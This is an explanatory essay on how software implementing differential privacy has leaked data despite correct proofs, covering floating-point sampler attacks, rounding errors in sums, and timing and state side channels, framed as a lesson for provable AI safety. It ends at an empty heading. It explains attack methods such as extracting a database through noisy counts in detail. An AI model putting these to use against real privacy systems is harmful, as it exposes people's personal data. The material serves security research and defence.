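# What broken differential privacy implementations show about provable AI safety guarantees

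## What does a proof of differential privacy promise?

Differential privacy is a mathematical definition of privacy for statistics about people. An organisation that holds personal data, such as a census bureau or a hospital, adds random noise to its statistics before publishing them, and a theorem bounds how much the published statistics can reveal about any one person. The theorems are correct, but software meant to implement them has leaked more than they allow, and some of it still does. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) audited 12 open-source libraries and found 13 violations that undermine the libraries' guarantees.

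The same worry applies to guaranteed safe AI, a family of proposals under which developers would deploy an AI system only with a quantitative proof that it meets a formal statement of safety. The proof would be about a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings, but people would rely on it for the system they actually run. Engineers have relied on differential privacy proofs in this way for well over a decade, mostly in public, so we can study how it goes wrong.

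### The definition

Deleting names from a dataset does little to protect the people in it. In 1997 Latanya Sweeney found the medical record of the governor of Massachusetts in a database without names by matching gender, zip code and birth date against the public voter roll. Near and Darais (2023) retell the case in their draft of *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* for the US standards agency NIST. Publishing only totals does not protect people either. Dwork and Roth (2013), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, imagine asking a medical database how many people in it have the sickle cell trait and how many people not named X have it. Both answers cover a large group, but subtracting the second from the first reveals whether X has the trait.

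Noise blocks the subtraction, and differential privacy is a way of stating how much noise is enough. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2017), the journal version of the founding 2006 paper, defines it for a *mechanism*, a randomized algorithm that takes a dataset and returns an answer. The definition compares how the mechanism behaves on two *neighbouring datasets*, which differ in one person's record. Some authors let neighbours differ by adding or removing a record, while others replace one record with another. A replacement amounts to a removal plus an addition, so a mechanism with a privacy loss of 1 under addition and removal may have a loss of 2 under replacement.

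A mechanism $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets $x$ and $x'$ and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(x) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \Pr[M(x') \in S] + \delta.$$

The probabilities come only from the mechanism's random choices. The inequality does not depend on what an attacker already knows, so a voter roll does not help them. *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2012) gives an equivalent reading for when delta is zero: whatever an attacker believed beforehand, seeing the output changes the odds between $x$ and $x'$ by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$.

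Epsilon therefore sets the strength of the guarantee. The factor grows exponentially with epsilon, from about 2.7 at an epsilon of 1 to about 148 at 5 and about 485 million at 20. Near and Darais describe a rough consensus that values up to 1 give strong protection in most cases, but they note that many deployments have used values between 1 and 20. A larger value may still protect people in some settings, but the theorem alone gives little reason to think so.

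Delta allows for rare failures, and it has to be tiny. A mechanism that publishes each person's full record with a probability of one in a million satisfies the inequality with epsilon at zero and delta at one in a million, yet on a database of a million people it exposes one person per release on average. Dwork and colleagues use a similar example to explain why they compare probabilities by their ratio. Setting delta to zero rules out such a mechanism, because any output that is possible on one dataset must then also be possible on its neighbour. Otherwise the ratio would be infinite, and no finite epsilon could bound it.

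Even in theory, differential privacy does not protect people from every harm a study may cause them. A study may show that smoking causes cancer, and a smoker's insurance premiums may rise as a result. Dwork and Roth do not count this as a loss of privacy, because the study would have reached the same conclusion without that smoker's data.

### A count of 10 or 11

Suppose a hospital wants to publish how many of its patients have a certain diagnosis. An attacker knows that exactly ten patients other than Alice have it and wants to find out whether she does too. The count is 10 if she does not have it and 11 if she does, so the attacker could learn her diagnosis from the exact figure.

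The amount of noise the hospital needs depends on the query's *sensitivity*, the most that its exact answer can change between neighbouring datasets. One person can change a count by at most 1, so a count has sensitivity 1. If the hospital instead added up patients' incomes, each capped at 100,000, one person could change the total by 100,000, so the noise would have to be 100,000 times as large.

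The standard recipe, the *Laplace mechanism*, computes the exact answer and adds a random number $Y$ from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away exponentially on both sides:

$$h(y) = \frac{1}{2\lambda}\, e^{-|y|/\lambda}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\text{sensitivity}}{\varepsilon}.$$

For a count the scale $\lambda$ is $1/\varepsilon$. With epsilon at 1 it is 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4. Say the hospital publishes 12.3. If the true count is 11, the noise was 1.3, and if it is 10, the noise was 2.3. The ratio of the two densities at that output is

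$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-1.3}}{\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-2.3}} \approx \frac{0.136}{0.050} \approx 2.72 = e^{1}.$$

This is the most that an epsilon of 1 permits. An attacker who gave even odds that Alice has the diagnosis can now be 73% confident that she does, and no output could raise that confidence further. An output of 10.5 is equally far from both counts, so the attacker learns nothing from it. An output of 8 is also 2.72 times as likely under one count as the other, but here the lower count is the likelier one.

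For any real number $t$, the distances $|t-10|$ and $|t-11|$ differ by at most 1, so the ratio of the densities at $t$ lies between $e^{-1}$ and $e^{1}$. Adding up the densities over a set of outputs preserves this bound. Dwork and colleagues prove the result for every numerical query by replacing the 1 with the query's sensitivity.

This argument depends on the sensitivity and on the exact shape of the noise, which matters at least as much as its size. Casacuberta, Shoemate and colleagues (2022), in *Widespread Underestimation of Sensitivity in Differentially Private Libraries*, point out that if a programmer underestimates the sensitivity by a factor of 5, a nominal epsilon of 1 is really an epsilon of 5, and the permitted ratio rises from 2.7 to 148. Mironov gives a toy example of the problem with shape. If the noise were always an even number, an even answer would prove that the count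 was 10 and an odd answer that it was 11, however large the noise.

The *composition* property means that the epsilons of separate analyses add up. Ten analyses of the same data with an epsilon of 0.1 each have a combined epsilon of at most 1, provided that each draws its noise independently. Organisations treat the total as a privacy budget. A second property, *post-processing*, means that further calculation on a published answer cannot weaken the guarantee unless it uses the original data again. Together, these properties let engineers build large systems out of small mechanisms. For example, private training of a neural network computes a noisy sum at each training step. However, an error in one small mechanism can spread to everything built on it.

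### Three statements

When the hospital publishes 12.3 and calls the release private, it relies on three statements:

- (a) The mechanism on paper is private.
- (b) This program, on this machine, carries out that mechanism.
- (c) Therefore this release is private.

The theorem establishes only (a). Statement (b) is about a program, a compiler, a processor and a source of random bits, none of which appear in the proof above. People who cite the theorem to support (c) are assuming (b), usually without evidence as strong as the proof.

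One can assume less by applying the inequality directly to the program. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (Kifer, Messing et al., 2020) describes differential privacy as a constraint on "algorithms and code". A program can be private without reproducing the Laplace distribution perfectly, as long as it satisfies the inequality, perhaps with a slightly larger epsilon. But a proof about a program still needs a description of what the machine does with each instruction, so (b) becomes the assumption that the real machine fits that description. Better proofs still depend on this assumption, but they move it to a lower level, which may well make it safer.

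The *idealized model* is the mathematical object that a theorem is about. In the hospital example, it is a rule that turns a dataset into a probability distribution over the real numbers. An *implementation gap* is any difference between the idealized model and the running system that can make the theorem's conclusion false for the system. Many differences are harmless. If the hospital rounds 12.3 to 12 before publishing, the system differs from the idealized model, but the privacy guarantee still holds because post-processing preserves it.

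The *trusted computing base* is every part of a system that the proof does not check but that must behave correctly for the guarantee to hold. For the hospital's count, it includes the database engine, the code that calculates the sensitivity, the random-number generator and the *sampler*, which turns random bits into Laplace noise. It also includes people, since the holder of the raw data usually has to keep it secret. Near and Darais call a guarantee meaningless once a trust assumption of this kind fails. A *side channel* is anything an observer can measure, such as running time, that the specification does not count as output.

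Implementation gaps in private systems come in three main kinds.

The proof for the count assumes real-number arithmetic, since it covers "any real number $t$" and draws noise from a continuous distribution. Computers approximate real numbers with *floating point*, a finite and unevenly spaced set of values. The assumption is visible in the notation, but nobody listed it as a condition of deployment. Mironov built an attack that exploits the difference, and in 2012 all four publicly available general-purpose systems turned out to be vulnerable to it. Libraries have since added defences, but *Dithered Gaussian Mechanism for Randomness-Efficient Differential Privacy* (2026) reports that these help without removing the underlying mismatch.

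The differential privacy inequality applies to sets of outputs, so someone has to decide what counts as an output. Dwork and colleagues define the attacker's view as the messages exchanged and the attacker's internal state and random choices. This definition leaves out response time, but experiments in *Are We There Yet?* (2021) showed that the time a program takes to draw its noise can reveal how large the noise was.

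A proof of differential privacy starts from a dataset and a query of known sensitivity. A working system also has to load and clean the records, cap extreme values, calculate the sensitivity and track the privacy budget, and programmers write most of that code without proofs. Cebere and colleagues say the basic noise mechanisms are usually sound and attribute most violations in practice to mistakes in this surrounding code.

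The boundaries are not sharp. Casacuberta and colleagues found that rounding and overflow can make the sensitivity of a plain sum much larger than the textbook formula gives. Here a numeric assumption failed in code that few people had considered the delicate part. Still, the division resembles the one in the NIST draft, where Near and Darais list floating-point arithmetic, timing channels and "backend issues" as the main difficulties in implementing a mechanism.

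### Why privacy is a useful test case

Differential privacy is close to a best case for provable guarantees. Its definition is a single inequality. People disagree about the right value of epsilon and what counts as one person's data, but once those are fixed, the claim has a definite meaning. The proofs for the basic mechanisms fit on a page, and generations of students have worked through them, so when a system built on the Laplace mechanism leaks, an error in the theorem is unlikely to be the cause. The fault is almost certainly in statement (b) or in something the specification left out.

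Large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have deployed differential privacy, and NIST finished its guidelines in March 2025 partly to help organisations understand vendors' claims about their products. The failures therefore extend beyond student projects and research prototypes.

Most usefully, the guarantee is a number that outsiders can check. In a *privacy audit*, a tester runs the program many times on two neighbouring datasets and tries to tell from each output which dataset produced it. If the program has the epsilon and delta that its makers claim, every possible guessing strategy obeys

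$$\text{true positive rate} \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \text{false positive rate} + \delta.$$

Suppose a program is claimed to have an epsilon of 1 and a delta of zero, and a tester wrongly announces "Alice is in the data" in 10% of the runs without her. If the claim is true, the tester can correctly announce it in at most 27% of the runs with her. If the tester does so in 50% of them, over enough runs to rule out chance, the claim is false and the real epsilon is at least 1.6 (the natural logarithm of 5). The tester does not need to know whether the leak comes from arithmetic, timing or a coding mistake, as long as the measurements include whatever is leaking.

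A successful attack refutes the claimed epsilon, but a failed one doesn't confirm it, because the tester may have chosen the wrong pair of datasets or a weak guessing strategy.

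## What goes wrong when a proof assumes real numbers?

The proof for the hospital's count assumes exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds each result to a floating-point number. The rounding error is usually around one part in $10^{16}$, too small for a hospital to notice in a statistic, yet it can break the privacy guarantee completely.

Most programs represent real numbers with *doubles*, 64-bit floating-point numbers that work like scientific notation in base 2. One bit holds the sign, 11 hold the exponent and 52 hold the digits. There are as many doubles between 1/4 and 1/2 as between 1/2 and 1, or between 1 and 2, so the gaps between neighboring doubles widen as the numbers grow. The gap is $2^{-53}$ just below 1 and $2^{-52}$ just above it. When the exact sum of two doubles falls into a gap, the processor returns the nearest double.

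### Outputs that can never occur

The textbook way to produce Laplace noise starts from a random fraction $U$ between 0 and 1 and a fair coin for the sign:

$$Y = \pm \lambda \ln U.$$

With exact arithmetic, $Y$ has the Laplace distribution. In a program, $U$ comes from an evenly spaced grid. When Mironov compared libraries in 2012, Python used multiples of $2^{-53}$ and C# used multiples of $1/(2^{31}-1)$. The logarithm squeezes this grid in some places, so that several values of $U$ round to the same double, and stretches it in others, so that the program can never produce some doubles.

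A tiny number format is enough to show the consequences. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant binary digits. Its numbers go up in steps of 1/16 between 1/4 and 1/2, 1/8 between 1/2 and 1, 1/4 between 1 and 2, and 1/2 between 2 and 4. Let $U$ be 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 or 1 with equal probability, and set $\lambda$ to 1, which should give a count an epsilon of 1. The exact values of $-\ln U$ are about 1.386, 0.693, 0.288 and 0, and they round to 1.5, 0.75, 0.3125 and 0. If Alice is the only patient who might have the diagnosis, the true count is 0 or 1, and these are all the answers that the program can publish:

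| Noise | Answer if the count is 0 | Answer if the count is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| −0.75 | −0.75 | 0.25 |
| −0.3125 | −0.3125 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.3125 | 0.3125 | 1.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

(Two entries in the last column involve rounding. The exact sum 0.6875 lies halfway between 0.625 and 0.75, and the standard rule for ties picks 0.75. The sum 1.3125 rounds to 1.25.)

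Only 0.75 appears in both answer columns, and it comes up one time in eight under either count. In the other seven cases, the attacker can tell for certain from the published answer whether Alice has the diagnosis. The noise has a sensible size and spread, but adding it to the two counts produces different sets of numbers.

Doubles are spaced far more finely than this, but they fail in the same way. For counts of 0 and 1 and an epsilon of 1/3, Mironov found that the double two steps above 1.5 can come only from a count of 1, while the double three steps above 1.5 can come only from a count of 0. An attacker can therefore check, for each candidate count, whether any $U$ on the grid would have produced the published answer. This takes little computation because the attacker can run the sampling formula backwards, as Holohan and Braghin (2021) point out in *Secure Random Sampling in Differential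 Privacy*.

When delta is zero, a single output that only one of the two counts can produce makes the ratio of probabilities infinite, whatever the claimed epsilon. A positive delta must be at least the total probability of such outputs. In Mironov's measurements on counts of 0 and 1, this probability was close to 100% for small amounts of noise and never fell below 35%, so delta would have to be at least 0.35, which is useless as a privacy guarantee.

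Adding more noise does not help. Mironov also tried counts of 100 and 101 with $\lambda$ at one million, which gives a nominal epsilon of one in a million. A single answer still ruled out one of the two counts almost 40% of the time. Where an answer is small compared with $\lambda$, doubles lie much closer together than the values the sampler can produce. Mironov's estimate implies that near 1,000 the sampler produces only about one double in a thousand, so an answer that is possible with a count of 100 is very unlikely to be possible with 101 too. After ten such queries, the total epsilon would be only 0.00001, but the chance that the attacker was still unsure would be less than 1%.

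So a tiny numeric error caused a large loss of privacy, even though engineers usually judge an error by its size and would consider one in the sixteenth digit harmless. Differential privacy limits the ratio between the probabilities of the same set of outputs on two datasets that differ in one person's data, and it treats outputs that differ only in the sixteenth digit as distinct. If rounding moves all the probability from one double to the next on only one of the datasets, the first double has a probability of zero on that dataset but can still occur on the other, and the ratio becomes infinite.

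### From a broken definition to a stolen database

The four vulnerable systems, PINQ, Airavat, Fuzz and GUPT, differed in language and design but used variants of the same sampling formula. (Airavat's release had only a placeholder for its noise generator, so Mironov tested it with the library its designers had used in their own measurements.) Airavat, Fuzz and GUPT had elaborate defences against covert leaks. The attack bypassed these defences by using the noisy answer itself, which the systems released on purpose because the theorem made it look safe.

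An infinite privacy loss might not matter in practice, so Mironov also tried to extract a whole database through PINQ. The attacker could ask only for noisy counts of records that begin with a given string of characters. The attack first counts the records starting with each possible character. Each noisy answer rules out about 40% of the wrong counts, so repeated queries soon leave one candidate. The attack then extends every prefix that has a nonzero count by one more character, and repeats this until it has the complete records. It recovered 18,000 records in fewer than 1,000 queries, with a total epsilon below one millionth. If the privacy guarantee had held, the attacker's odds could have shifted by a factor of at most 1.000001.

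### Snapping and its conditions

Mironov considered two simple repairs and found that both fail. One is to round the noise to a coarse grid, say multiples of $2^{-32}$, before adding it. This works for counts, but if the exact answers on two neighbouring datasets differ by $2^{-33}$, their noisy answers fall on two grids with no points in common. The other is to make the sampler able to produce every double. This fails because of a problem that several libraries ran into years later.

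His own repair, the *snapping mechanism*, rounds after adding the noise. It limits the true answer to a range from $-B$ to $B$, adds Laplace noise, rounds the sum to the nearest multiple of $\Lambda$ (the smallest power of two that is at least $\lambda$) and limits the result to the same range again. The possible outputs are now the same for every dataset. If the arithmetic before the rounding were exact, the rounding would be harmless post-processing. Mironov proved that the errors in actual floating-point arithmetic add very little to this. For a query with a sensitivity of 1, the mechanism satisfies differential privacy with

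$$\varepsilon = \frac{1}{\lambda} + 2^{-49}\,\frac{B}{\lambda}, \qquad \text{provided } \lambda < B < 2^{46}\lambda.$$

With $\lambda$ at 10 and $B$ at one million, the second term is about $2 \times 10^{-10}$. The published counts would be less accurate, however, because $\Lambda$ is 16 at that setting and the hospital could publish only multiples of 16.

The conditions of the Laplace theorem cover the sensitivity and the scale of the noise, but not the machine's arithmetic. Mironov's snapping theorem includes explicit conditions on the arithmetic, so an engineer can check whether a particular machine meets them. The program must draw every double between 0 and 1 with a probability proportional to the gap between it and the next double, and addition, multiplication and the logarithm must all return the double nearest to the exact result. The floating-point standard requires this rounding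 for basic arithmetic, but the logarithm needs a special library. *Preserving differential privacy under finite-precision semantics* (2013) also notes that snapping relies on a full-precision logarithm.

### Gaussian noise and private deep learning

Mironov's attack applied to Laplace noise. Private machine learning mostly uses Gaussian noise, and common Gaussian samplers combine two random fractions, so an attacker cannot simply invert one formula. For some years researchers suspected that an attack on Gaussian noise was possible, but nobody had carried one out until *Are We There Yet?* presented a working attack.

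One popular sampler, the polar method, starts from two random fractions on a grid with spacing $1/R$. It turns them into coordinates $x_1$ and $x_2$ between −1 and 1, computes $r = x_1^2 + x_2^2$, and returns two noise values, $s_1$ and $s_2$. These satisfy

$$r = \exp\!\left(-\frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2}{2}\right).$$

Because both fractions are multiples of $1/R$, the number $r \cdot R^2$ must be an integer. An attacker who sees two consecutive noisy answers subtracts the candidate true values, computes $r \cdot R^2$ and checks whether the result is an integer. Rounding makes this test inexact, so the attack also tries 50 neighbouring doubles on each side, and it is still sometimes wrong. The Go language used a different sampler, whose output is almost always an integer multiplied by an entry from a table in the public source code. An attacker needs only one answer from this sampler and divides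 it by each table entry in turn.

For a private count that used Go's sampler, the attack produced an answer in at least 76% of trials, and at least 99% of those answers were correct. With the samplers in NumPy and PyTorch, two widely used Python libraries, it produced an answer in 1.7% to 92.8% of trials, depending on the settings, and at least 89% of those answers were correct.

The same method worked on private training of a neural network. At each training step, the program limits how much any one record can change the gradient (the direction in which the step adjusts the model), then adds Gaussian noise to the gradient. In the experiment, the attacker acted as a central server that received noisy gradients from a client and tried to tell which of two batches of handwritten digits the client had used. The model had 26,010 parameters, so each step gave the attacker 26,010 noisy numbers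 to test. When one batch contained a single digit class and the other had one image replaced by a zero, the attacker was right in up to 92.56% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. The success rate rose as the nominal epsilon fell, as it had for some of Mironov's settings.

This attack did no better than chance when the replaced image resembled the rest of the batch, because the two gradients were so close that their noisy versions fell among doubles with similar gaps. The guarantee has to hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets, so a privacy failure on one kind of record is enough to refute it. But the attack does not show that anyone could read arbitrary training data out of such models.

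### Libraries that had already adopted a fix

By 2021 the developers of the main open-source libraries knew about floating-point attacks and had added defences. Few had adopted the defences researchers had proposed, which often were complicated, reduced accuracy or worked for only one mechanism. IBM's diffprivlib used the method of Holohan and Braghin, which combines several random samples to make reversing the calculation computationally infeasible. SmartNoise Core and OpenDP used a high-precision arithmetic library to produce noise without holes.

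Haney, Desfontaines and colleagues (2022), in *Precision-based attacks and interval refining*, broke all three without reversing any calculation. Their attack needed only the fact that adding any double to 1 gives a multiple of $2^{-53}$. A double larger than 0.5 in size is already such a multiple, and so is 1, so their sum is too. A smaller double gives a result between 0.5 and 1.5, where every double is a multiple of $2^{-53}$. Adding noise to 0 returns the noise unchanged, and small noise values can fall between these multiples. An attacker who sees such an answer therefore knows that the count was 0 and not 1. For Laplace noise with a scale of 1, about 25% of outputs revealed the count this way.

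The three-digit format above behaves the same way. Every answer in the column for a count of 1 is a multiple of 1/8, but the other column contains 0.3125, which is not. Filling the holes in the noise cannot fix this, because the addition drops the digits. Mironov rejected hole-filling in 2012 for this reason. He worked through the same case, with counts of 0 and 1 and multiples of $2^{-53}$, but the libraries still adopted a version of the idea.

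Desfontaines notes in *Tiny bits matter* that users of SmartNoise Core and OpenDP had to switch on floating-point features with a flag, and that the documentation warned this might be dangerous. This partly excuses the two libraries, but Haney and colleagues found that SmartNoise SQL, which is built on these libraries, set the flag by default without warning its users. They also found the same weakness in code for medians and other quantiles, which SmartNoise Core users could run without the flag.

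Their repair, *interval refining*, draws the noisy answer directly from a Laplace distribution centred on the true answer, instead of adding noise to a stored number. It narrows the noisy answer down one random bit at a time. For a true count of 0 and a scale of 1, the first bit determines whether the answer is positive or negative. If it is positive, the next bit determines whether it lies between 0 and 0.69 or above 0.69. Each further bit splits the remaining probability in half. When every number in the remaining interval rounds to the same double, the program returns that double. The result has the same distribution as an exact Laplace draw followed by rounding, so it keeps the epsilon of the ideal mechanism.

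The boundaries between intervals may be irrational, so the program computes slightly wider intervals that are certain to contain the true ones. An interval that is too wide only makes the program draw more bits. The proof shows that the output distribution approaches the ideal one as the number of rounds grows. In a test of 20 million samples with 63 random bits per round, 98% finished in one round and none needed more than two. The argument still relies on the random bits and on Arb, the C library that computes the intervals, but relying on them is a much narrower assumption than exact arithmetic.

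### Noise in whole numbers

Another answer is to avoid real numbers. The discrete Laplace distribution gives each integer $k$ a probability proportional to $e^{-|k|/\lambda}$. Whether the true count is 10 or 11, every integer is a possible answer, and its probabilities in the two cases differ by a factor of at most $e^{1/\lambda}$. The proof is the same as in the continuous case, but a computer can sample from this distribution exactly. To do so, it mainly needs to simulate a coin that lands heads with probability $e^{-x}$. It can toss coins with probabilities $x$, $x/2$, $x/3$ and so on until one lands tails, then count the result as heads if the number of tosses is odd. If $x$ is a fraction, so are all these probabilities, and nothing needs rounding.

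*Optimal Pure Differentially Private Sparse Histograms in Deterministic Linear Time* (2025) lists discrete noise as a solution to floating-point attacks, and discrete noise is probably the cleanest solution for counts. It is less convenient for other uses. *Dithered Gaussian Mechanism for Randomness-Efficient Differential Privacy* points out that discrete Gaussian noise does not automatically have the same guarantees as continuous Gaussian noise, and that many analyses of private training apply specifically to the continuous kind. Some discrete samplers also leak information through their running time.

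Exact algorithms can also have inexact implementations. OpenDP's discrete Laplace sampler followed a published construction with a correctness proof. In *Detection and Resolution of Periodic Artifacts in OpenDP's Discrete Laplace Sampler*, Gerolimetto Fabrello, Rossi and colleagues (2026) drew a million samples from it and found evenly spaced ripples in the histogram. They tested each layer of the sampler in turn until they reached a simulated coin flip that should land heads with probability $e^{-x}$. In their test, it landed heads 66.96% of the time instead of 66.43%.

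The cause was a faulty division in dashu, an outside library for exact fractions. To divide $a/b$ by $k$, the library found $g$, the greatest common divisor of $a$ and $k$, then computed the new denominator as $(b/g) \cdot k$ instead of $b \cdot (k/g)$. These expressions are equal for real numbers, but they can differ for whole numbers because $g$ may not divide $b$ and integer division drops the remainder. Dividing 2/5 by 2 should give 1/5, but the faulty formula rounds 5/2 down to 2 and gives 1/4. A programmer had corrected the mistake in dashu's development version in February 2024, but no official release included the correction. OpenDP replaced the division with its own code in March 2026.

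Gerolimetto Fabrello and colleagues also compared a million noisy counts from each of two neighbouring datasets at a claimed epsilon of 0.1. More outputs exceeded the permitted ratio than chance would explain. The researchers did not calculate the real epsilon, and they call the privacy violation a conjecture based on this evidence. The damage looks much milder than in Mironov's attack, because slightly wrong probabilities increase the ratio a little, whereas slightly wrong output values can make it infinite.

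Fixed-point algorithms, which store every number as a whole multiple of some small unit, can also leak private data if they multiply the noise after drawing it. Mironov had written that such algorithms were immune to his attack. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Continuous Noise Sampling for Multi-Party Differential Privacy*, attacked fixed-point designs in which several servers jointly compute a statistic without seeing the raw data. The proofs for these designs had assumed infinite precision. The servers draw noise with a scale of 1 and then multiply it by the scale they need, so if the multiplier is 3, the noise is always a multiple of three units. Suppose the exact answer is 10 units on one dataset and 11 on the other. A published answer of 13 must then have come from the first dataset, because 13 differs from 10 by a multiple of three but from 11 by only two.

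Fu and Wang tested two such designs: Orchard, for private statistics, and DP-BREM+, for joint training of a model. The attack identified the right dataset in nearly 100% of trials whenever the multiplier was at least 2. It succeeded even when the datasets differed by one randomly chosen record, a harder case than the similar-image test that the Gaussian attack had failed. The published code for both designs left out the samplers described in their papers, so Fu and Wang wrote their own from those descriptions. The result is therefore strong evidence against the designs, but doesn't show that anyone's data leaked. Their repair draws discrete noise at the full scale from the start, so that every multiple of the unit is possible.

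### Sums that move too far

In *How to Break, Then Fix, Differential Privacy on Finite Computers*, Desfontaines and Haney (2023) presented interval refining as a remedy for every attack that exploits floating-point behaviour. That may be right for attacks on the noise, but the errors in sensitivity arise earlier, while the program is adding up the data.

A sum of five numbers, each between 1.25 and 1.375, has a textbook sensitivity of 1.375 − 1.25 = 0.125 when neighbouring datasets differ by replacing one number. A computer that keeps four significant binary digits represents numbers between 4 and 8 in steps of 1/2. If the first four numbers are all 1.25, their computed sum is exactly 5. Adding a fifth 1.25 gives 6.25, which is halfway between 6 and 6.5 and rounds to 6 under the rule for ties. Adding 1.375 instead gives 6.375, which rounds to 6.5. The computed sums differ by 0.5, four times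 the textbook sensitivity, so noise with a nominal epsilon of 1 would give an actual epsilon of at least 4.

This is a small instance of a construction by Casacuberta and colleagues. In general, a single rounding can multiply the sensitivity of a sum of $n$ numbers by $n-1$, for suitable values of $n$. They found several other ways to the same result:

- **Repeated rounding.** Small errors in the same direction can pile up. In one example with about a billion doubles, removing one record changes the computed sum by 33 times the textbook sensitivity.
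- **Order.** In the three-digit format, adding eight 1s and then four 2s gives 16. Adding the 2s first gives 8, and then every further 1 disappears, because 8 + 1 rounds back to 8. Two copies of the same data can therefore have very different sums.
- **Overflow.** Fixed-size integers usually wrap around, so adding 1 to the largest possible total gives the smallest one.

Mironov had warned about this too, in 2012, when he described two lists of numbers whose exact sums differ by 1 and whose computed sums differ by 129. Casacuberta and colleagues explain that this did not yet break a library because some of the numbers were above one billion, so a program using the textbook formula would have added far more noise than a difference of 129 requires. Mironov also suggested fixing the problem with Kahan summation, which keeps track of rounding errors, but the single-rounding attack works against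 that as well.

Every library studied scaled its noise to the textbook value. The single-rounding attack worked on Google's library, IBM's diffprivlib, OpenDP and SmartNoise, and Chorus. Repeated rounding and reordering affected the same libraries and also PINQ, although the full attack on PINQ needed so many records that the test ran out of memory. The overflow attack worked only on diffprivlib, which summed integers with wraparound and then added floating-point noise. Neither step was wrong on its own, because the release would have been private if the noise had wrapped around as well.

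In one experiment with a claimed epsilon of at most 1, Casacuberta and colleagues guessed the right dataset in all but 3 of 20,000 runs. With an epsilon of 1, someone guessing between two equally likely datasets should be right at most about 73% of the time. The datasets were contrived and are unlikely to arise by accident. But an analyst who can choose how a system transforms each record before summing can turn ordinary data into such a dataset and learn one person's secret bit. The risk is therefore greatest in systems that answer queries from outsiders, and much smaller for a statistical office that publishes a fixed set of tables.

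The maintainers of the affected libraries responded that they were working on fixes. One repair that Casacuberta and colleagues recommend is to round each record to a whole number of small units, sum these as integers, add discrete noise, and only then convert the result to floating point. The integer sum has its textbook sensitivity as long as the program prevents or correctly handles overflow. Rounding in the final conversion is post-processing, so it doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee.

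## What leaks through channels the proof does not mention?

Suppose the hospital lets outside researchers send it small programs to run on its patient records. One researcher submits a program that always returns 0, but pauses for an hour first if Alice has a certain diagnosis. The answer is the same whatever the records contain, so the program satisfies the differential privacy inequality with epsilon equal to zero. The researcher can still learn whether Alice has the diagnosis by timing how long the program takes to return.

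The theorem remains true because the specification defines only the returned number as an output. Fixing every rounding error in the hospital's arithmetic would not affect this attack.

### Timing, state and budget

In *Differential Privacy Under Fire*, Haeberlen, Pierce and Narayan (2011) studied systems that accept queries from untrusted analysts. Each query consists of the analyst's code, which runs separately on each record, and a step that combines the results and adds noise. A remote analyst can observe the answer, when it arrives, and whether the system accepts or refuses the query. A privacy guarantee would have to cover all three together.

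Their timing attack resembles the one on Alice. The code returns 0 for every record but pauses for a second on the record the attacker is looking for. A simple time limit doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can make the code take two milliseconds on every record except the target, where it stops immediately. The code can also use so much memory on the target that the rest of the query slows down.

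In the state attack, the code sets a global variable when it reaches the target, and from then on it returns 1 for each record instead of 0. If 5,000 records come after the target, the sum changes by 5,001, but the system adds only enough noise to hide a change of 1. The leak is in the answer itself, because the sensitivity was calculated as if the code handled each record independently.

The budget attack runs an extra private query when it finds the target. This uses some of the privacy budget, and the analyst then checks how much is left.

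All three attacks worked on PINQ, whose download page warned that the code was not hardened. Airavat deducted from the privacy budget before running a query, so the budget attack failed, but the timing attack worked. Airavat's defence against global variables also leaked information. If the analyst's code tried to change one, Airavat rejected the whole query, so an attacker could write code that tried this only on the target's record and see whether the query was rejected. Airavat's designers knew about the timing channel and argued that it could carry very little information. Haeberlen and colleagues replied that one bit is too much if it answers the attacker's question.

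They built Fuzz to close all three channels. Its query language has no global variables, and a type checker works out how much of the privacy budget a query will use before the query touches any data. Fuzz also gives the analyst's code the same amount of time on each record. It waits if the code finishes early, and if the code runs over, it stops the code and uses a default value that the analyst supplied with the query. The default is safe because one person's record can trigger it at most once and its value lies within the range that the noise already covers.

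Haeberlen and colleagues tested five malicious queries, with 100 runs in each configuration. Without protection, the target's presence changed the running time by more than a second for four of the queries and by 6 milliseconds for the fifth. With their system, Fuzz, the difference was below one microsecond for all five. Fuzz made ordinary queries take 2.5 to 6.8 times as long and required the number of records to be public. They conclude that Fuzz "effectively closes all known remotely exploitable channels".

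### Slow additions in Fuzz

Fuzz's designers controlled the timing of the analyst's code but not of their own loop, which adds up the results. They assumed that the loop's running time depends only on the number of records. *On Subnormal Floating Point and Abnormal Timing* (Andrysco, Kohlbrenner and colleagues, 2015) showed that it also depends on the numbers being added.

Computers store the doubles closest to zero, those below about $2.2 \times 10^{-308}$ in magnitude, in a *subnormal* format that many processors handle slowly. On one Intel chip, a multiplication took 4 clock cycles with ordinary numbers and more than 200 with a subnormal one.

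To exploit this, the attacker's code returns $10^{-310}$ for the target and 0 for every other record. This value is far too small to visibly change the noisy answer. But once the loop has added it, the running total is subnormal, and every later addition is slow. If the target comes early in a database of a million records, almost a million additions are slow.

Andrysco and colleagues tried this on a million rows of census data, looking for a 59-year-old woman who earned more than $200,000. The query took 50.489 seconds on average when the database contained her record and 50.309 seconds when it did not. They ran the query only four times on each database, but the slowest run without her record was 0.15 seconds faster than the fastest run with it.

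A time limit on the loop would not have helped, because no default total could hide that Fuzz had interrupted the sum. Andrysco and colleagues instead wrote a fixed-point arithmetic library in which each operation always takes the same time. With it, all their queries, malicious or not, took between 50.717 and 50.771 seconds, and they could not find a new attack. Failing to find an attack is weaker evidence than finding one would be. The library also relies on basic integer instructions taking constant time. Intel's integer division took from 31 to 71 cycles depending on the numbers, so they had to build division out of simpler steps.

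### Noise that takes longer to draw

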